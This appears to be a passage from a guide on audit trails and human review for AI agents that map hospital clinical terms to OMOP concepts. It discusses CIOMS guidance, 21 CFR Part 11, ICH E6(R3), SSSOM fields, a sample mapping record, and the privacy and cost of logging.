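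The boundary between "in the loop" and "on the loop" is imprecise. The executive summary of the same report describes "on the loop" as a person checking a decision or result after a machine has produced it. By that definition, an expert who reviews every finished proposal could be on the loop, but the later chapter would put the same expert in the loop. CIOMS acknowledges that the boundaries vary between sources. Readers therefore learn little about a study's mappings from the statement "we had a human in the loop" unless the team also reports what share people reviewed, what they saw and whether they could change the answer.

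CIOMS states that some human oversight is always necessary, and that a team that leaves people out of an important process should justify this with a risk assessment. It also warns that human review does not guarantee accuracy, and that highly accurate systems may need special monitoring because people tend to miss very rare errors.

### Testing and documenting the system

CIOMS recommends testing how people and AI perform together when they share a task. It notes that people working in drug safety have little experience with such studies, and that the studies must allow for differences in skill between reviewers. Such differences mattered in the Seoul experiment, where one of the three mappers accounted for most of the gain. CIOMS also suggests checking whether people can readily spot the AI's errors and whether the combined process does better than manual work.

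The CIOMS report calls the reasons that language models write for their answers "language artifacts" that give no direct access to the model's computation. It suggests that organisations may prefer justifications with links to the source text, and may want to test whether a model's reasons are faithful before accepting them into an audit trail. Still, a team should probably keep any untested reasons that reviewers saw, labelled as the model's own text, because they may have influenced the decision.

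For each version of an AI system in routine use, CIOMS recommends documenting the source code, model architecture, training and test data, and performance results. A hospital that rents a commercial model may be unable to document all of this, because the supplier may not disclose the architecture or training data. The hospital can still record the supplier's version name, its own prompt and settings, and its test results. For the development stage, CIOMS expects a record of the important changes and the reasons for them, but not of every experiment.

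### US rules for electronic records

The main American rule is 21 CFR Part 11, in force since 1997. eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), current to 6 August 2026, covers electronic records that FDA regulations require and those that organisations submit to the agency under the laws it enforces.

Part 11 requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, so a mapper who types a new concept over the old one in an ordinary spreadsheet would break this rule. The provision does not require a reason for each change. It refers to "operator entries and actions" and was written long before language-model agents, so it is unclear how it applies to an agent's own actions.

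The signature rules are clearer and require a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. Each signature must belong to one individual, so an agent can't sign for a mapping, and neither can a group of curators who share a login.

*21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a guide from the software company IntuitionLabs, explains that the FDA uses discretion in enforcing some of the rule's provisions on validation, audit trails, and keeping and copying records. This discretion does not extend to the other FDA regulations that require the records, so a company may still need an audit trail to comply with those.

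### Good clinical practice for trials

ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on good clinical practice, covers trials that give people an investigational medicine and produce results meant for regulators. According to EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the principles and first annex took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025. The second annex, which covers trials that use data from routine care, takes effect on 15 January 2027.

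E6(R3) defines an audit trail more broadly than Part 11. The trail includes automated as well as manual actions, and should show who did what, when and, where applicable, why. Each correction should be attributed to the person or computer system that made it. An agent's proposal fits this definition.

The guideline also names medical coding as one of the steps that may be needed to finalise data before analysis. The sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, should confirm and document these steps under procedures set in advance. It should also be able to trace how the data changed during processing.

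A team should finish reviewing its mappings before the trial is unblinded. After that, staff may know which treatment each patient received, so correcting a mapping could look like an attempt to improve the result, even if the original mapping was plainly wrong. E6(R3) also allows changes to the data after unblinding only in exceptional circumstances. The investigator must authorise them, and the trial report must disclose them.

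The second annex makes sponsors responsible for overseeing how others extract, link and transform data for trials, and lists differences in terminology among the factors to consider. If a trial takes its main outcome from a hospital's OMOP database, the sponsor will have to confirm that the hospital's mappings are good enough. The sponsor may also need access to the original patient records, because the annex calls for closer checks on data that support key results.

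### The EMA-FDA principles and the reach of the rules

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA published ten joint principles on 14 January 2026. According to McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, they are not formal industry guidance but signal what future guidance may contain. Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice* lists the first four as human-centric design, a risk-based approach, adherence to relevant standards and a clear context of use.

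EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) covers AI that generates or analyses evidence at any stage of a medicine's life, including after it goes on sale. This seems to include an agent that maps hospital records for an observational drug safety study.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Regulated trials | Observational research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Binding US regulation | Covers records that the FDA requires or receives under its laws | Applies only if the records meet the same test |
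| ICH E6(R3), principles and first annex | Official guideline, in effect in the EU | Covered | Outside its scope |
| ICH E6(R3), second annex | Takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027 | Covers trials that use routine-care data, among others | Outside its scope |
| EMA-FDA principles | Non-binding | Relevant | Relevant if the study produces evidence about a medicine |
| CIOMS report | Non-binding | Relevant to drug safety work | Relevant to drug safety work |

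A university study of hospital records is therefore normally outside both Part 11 and E6(R3) if no regulator will use the study, although privacy law and the ethics committee's conditions may still apply. Keeping an audit trail is still sensible, because a hospital can't know which of its mappings a future regulated study will rely on and can't reconstruct a missing review history afterwards.

### SSSOM, a format for sharing mappings

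The Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM) is an open format that stores each mapping as a row in a table. Each row records the source term, the target concept, the relationship between them (such as "exact match", "broad match" or "narrow match") and the justification. A broad match always means the target is broader than the source, which avoids the confusion between Usagi's "wider" and other teams' "broader".

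The justification field, `mapping_justification`, holds a standard term for the method, such as lexical matching or manual curation. A clinical explanation can go in the comment field. The other useful fields include:

- `confidence`, a number from 0 to 1;
- `mapping_tool` and `mapping_tool_version`;
- `author_id` and `reviewer_id`, which identify the people responsible;
- `subject_source_version` and `object_source_version`, for the versions of the source and target vocabularies;
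- `mapping_date`.

These fields let another hospital separate mappings that a named person reviewed from those that came straight from a tool. The confidence numbers are harder to reuse, because 0.9 from one tool may mean something different from 0.9 from another.

SSSOM is better for publishing finished mappings than for recording how a team reached them. It has no dedicated fields for the prompt, the full candidate list or the order of events. Teams can add columns, but a separate log is a better place for a long history.

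### A sample audit record

The following invented record is for a free-text entry that a mapping agent made too specific. The numbers in brackets are OMOP concept identifiers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | M-01873, version 3 |
| Source term | "heart attack" |
| Source context | Hospital A, problem list, 640 entries; links to five examples that the hospital holds |
| Vocabulary version | OMOP vocabulary release of August 2026 |
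| Agent and model | Mapping agent 2.3; language model version of 1 July 2026 |
| Prompt | Version 14, with the full text and settings on file |
| Candidates, in order | Acute myocardial infarction (312327); Myocardial infarction (4329847); Old myocardial infarction (314666) |
| Agent's proposal | Acute myocardial infarction, exact match, confidence 0.93 |
| Agent's reason | "Heart attack" is the common name for acute myocardial infarction |
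| Reviewer A's decision | Rejected; changed to Myocardial infarction, exact match |
| Reviewer A's reason | "Acute" is not in the source term, and two examples describe events from years ago |
| Reviewer B's decision | Approved the change |

The history of the record would be:

| Time (UTC) | Who or what | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2026, 09:02:11 | Agent | Proposed 312327 (version 1) |
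| 16 September 2026, 13:40:05 | Reviewer A | Opened the record |
| 16 September 2026, 13:41:27 | Reviewer A | Changed 312327 to 4329847 (version 2) |
| 17 September 2026, 08:15:40 | Reviewer B | Approved 4329847 (version 3) |
| 20 September 2026, 02:00:00 | Database software | Used version 3 in database load 31 |

Reviewer A became the author of the mapping by choosing a different concept, so a second reviewer checks it. Without reviewer B, many tools would still mark the mapping "reviewed" even though nobody had checked the final answer.

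If the team publishes the mapping in SSSOM, it should list reviewer A as the author, reviewer B as the reviewer and manual curation as the justification. It should leave the confidence field empty, because the agent's 0.93 was for the concept that reviewer A rejected. Software that copied the score to the new concept would make it look as if the agent had given that concept 0.93.

The record stores the agent's output because running the agent again may not reproduce it. CIOMS notes that generative language models typically give different outputs for the same prompt, and a supplier may also withdraw the old model.

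### Tracing an error to the studies it affected

If the team later discovers that prompt 14 encouraged the agent to add "acute" to diagnoses, it can list all the mappings made with that prompt in which "acute" appears in the target term but not in the source term. Without a record of the prompt version, the team would have to search every mapping the agent had made.

Finding the affected studies takes more care, because the team has to check for studies that searched for the right concept as well as the wrong one. Suppose one wrong mapping was in the database for loads 31 to 34, and 18 studies used those loads. Three of the studies searched for the wrong concept and may have included patients who didn't belong. Five searched for the right concept and may have missed patients. If two studies did both, the team has six studies to rerun (3 + 5 − 2), and would have found only three of them by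 checking for the wrong concept alone.

This works only if the team keeps each study's concept lists and records which database load each one used. The search must also include broader concepts, since a study of all heart disease might have found the patients under either code and need no correction. Kineret's reloads apply the current mappings to past records, so reproducing an earlier result there would also require the earlier mappings or a copy of the data.

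### Re-review after an update

When a vocabulary update puts approved mappings out of date, software can compare the old and new releases and list every mapping whose target has changed in name, place in the hierarchy or status as a standard concept. People then need to review only those mappings.

That comparison will miss a better concept that the update has added. New concepts are most likely to improve mappings that were compromises to begin with. The Thai team's 2,083 results included about 300 with a broader, narrower or inexact target, or none at all. The team can search the new release for those 300 terms first if the records include these labels, but has to search for all 2,083 if the records show only "approved".

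A new language model changes the evidence for accepting future mappings without review, but it doesn't make existing mappings wrong. The error rate measured on the old model and the confidence threshold used with it may not apply to the new one. CIOMS suggests keeping a set of known inputs and outputs to check after every change, and sampling the outputs that the change is most likely to affect. In the example, the set should include "heart attack" with the reviewers' answer, so the team notices if a new model or prompt brings back the old mistake.

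The team can also run the new model over its old mappings to look for past errors, although this won't reveal errors that the new model also makes.

### What an audit trail cannot prove

Reviewer A had the sample record open for 82 seconds before changing it. They may have spent that time reading the examples or doing something else. The written reason is better evidence of attention because it mentions details from the examples, but most approvals have no such comment.

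Timestamps are more useful for finding reviews that can't have been careful. If someone approved 400 mappings one by one in ten minutes, they spent an average of 1.5 seconds on each. If all 400 have the same timestamp, the reviewer probably approved them as a group, which Usagi allows. A team could send such batches back for review. But reviewers who know about the check can easily leave records open for longer without reading them.

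A complete record can describe a wrong mapping. Two reviewers could have wrongly approved "Acute myocardial infarction" and still signed correctly and left an audit trail that satisfied every rule. Part 11's signature requirements make it hard for people to deny having approved a mapping, but they don't ensure that the mapping is correct. Measuring whether reviewers catch errors requires planted mistakes or an independent second review.

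### The cost of logging

Storage is cheap. If each record takes 20 kilobytes, Kineret's 64,000 mappings would need about 1.3 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick.

People's time costs much more. Writing a reason for each of 64,000 mappings would take about 533 hours at 30 seconds each. If reviewers wrote reasons only for the proposals they changed, and changed one in ten, the total would fall to about 53 hours. That seems a better use of their time, especially since people who must explain every approval may start pasting the same sentence each time. The team could still require reasons for all the mappings its main results depend on.

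For regulated trials, EMA's text of E6(R3) also calls for teams to validate the software before use, control who can access it, and carry out planned reviews of the audit trails. It allows teams to adjust the effort to the importance of the data. A team might therefore review the full history of every mapping for a trial's main safety outcome but only a sample of those for minor medical history.

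### The privacy of source text

The context that helps a reviewer can also identify a patient. Doctors sometimes type names, dates or family details into free-text fields, and a rare diagnosis at a small hospital may identify someone even without a name. An agent that sends this text to an outside company's model creates another copy, and a detailed log creates one more. CIOMS warns that language models could help re-identify patients, and mentions assessing the effects on data protection before deployment.

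Removing personal details from a log afterwards is difficult because an audit trail is supposed to preserve what was recorded. E6(R3) permits changes to an audit trail only in rare circumstances, such as when personal information was included by accident, and only if the change is logged and justified. Part 11's audit-trail provision has no equivalent exception, so keeping personal details out from the start is much safer.

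The sample record does this by linking to the five examples instead of copying them. Authorised reviewers at the hospital can open the links, while outsiders who receive the published mapping see only "heart attack" and its target. If the hospital deletes or moves the original notes, the links will stop working and later reviewers will have less evidence than the first ones had. Replacing the text with a hash, a fixed-length string of characters calculated from it, is a poor alternative. A hash can show that a note hasn't changed, but a reviewer can't recover the note's text from it, and an outsider could identify a short phrase by hashing a list of likely ones and looking for a match.

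In a trial, the context may also reveal which treatment a patient received, for example if a note mentions a side effect typical of one drug. E6(R3) requires safeguards to protect blinding when staff handle data, so mappers should see only the context they need to interpret the term.
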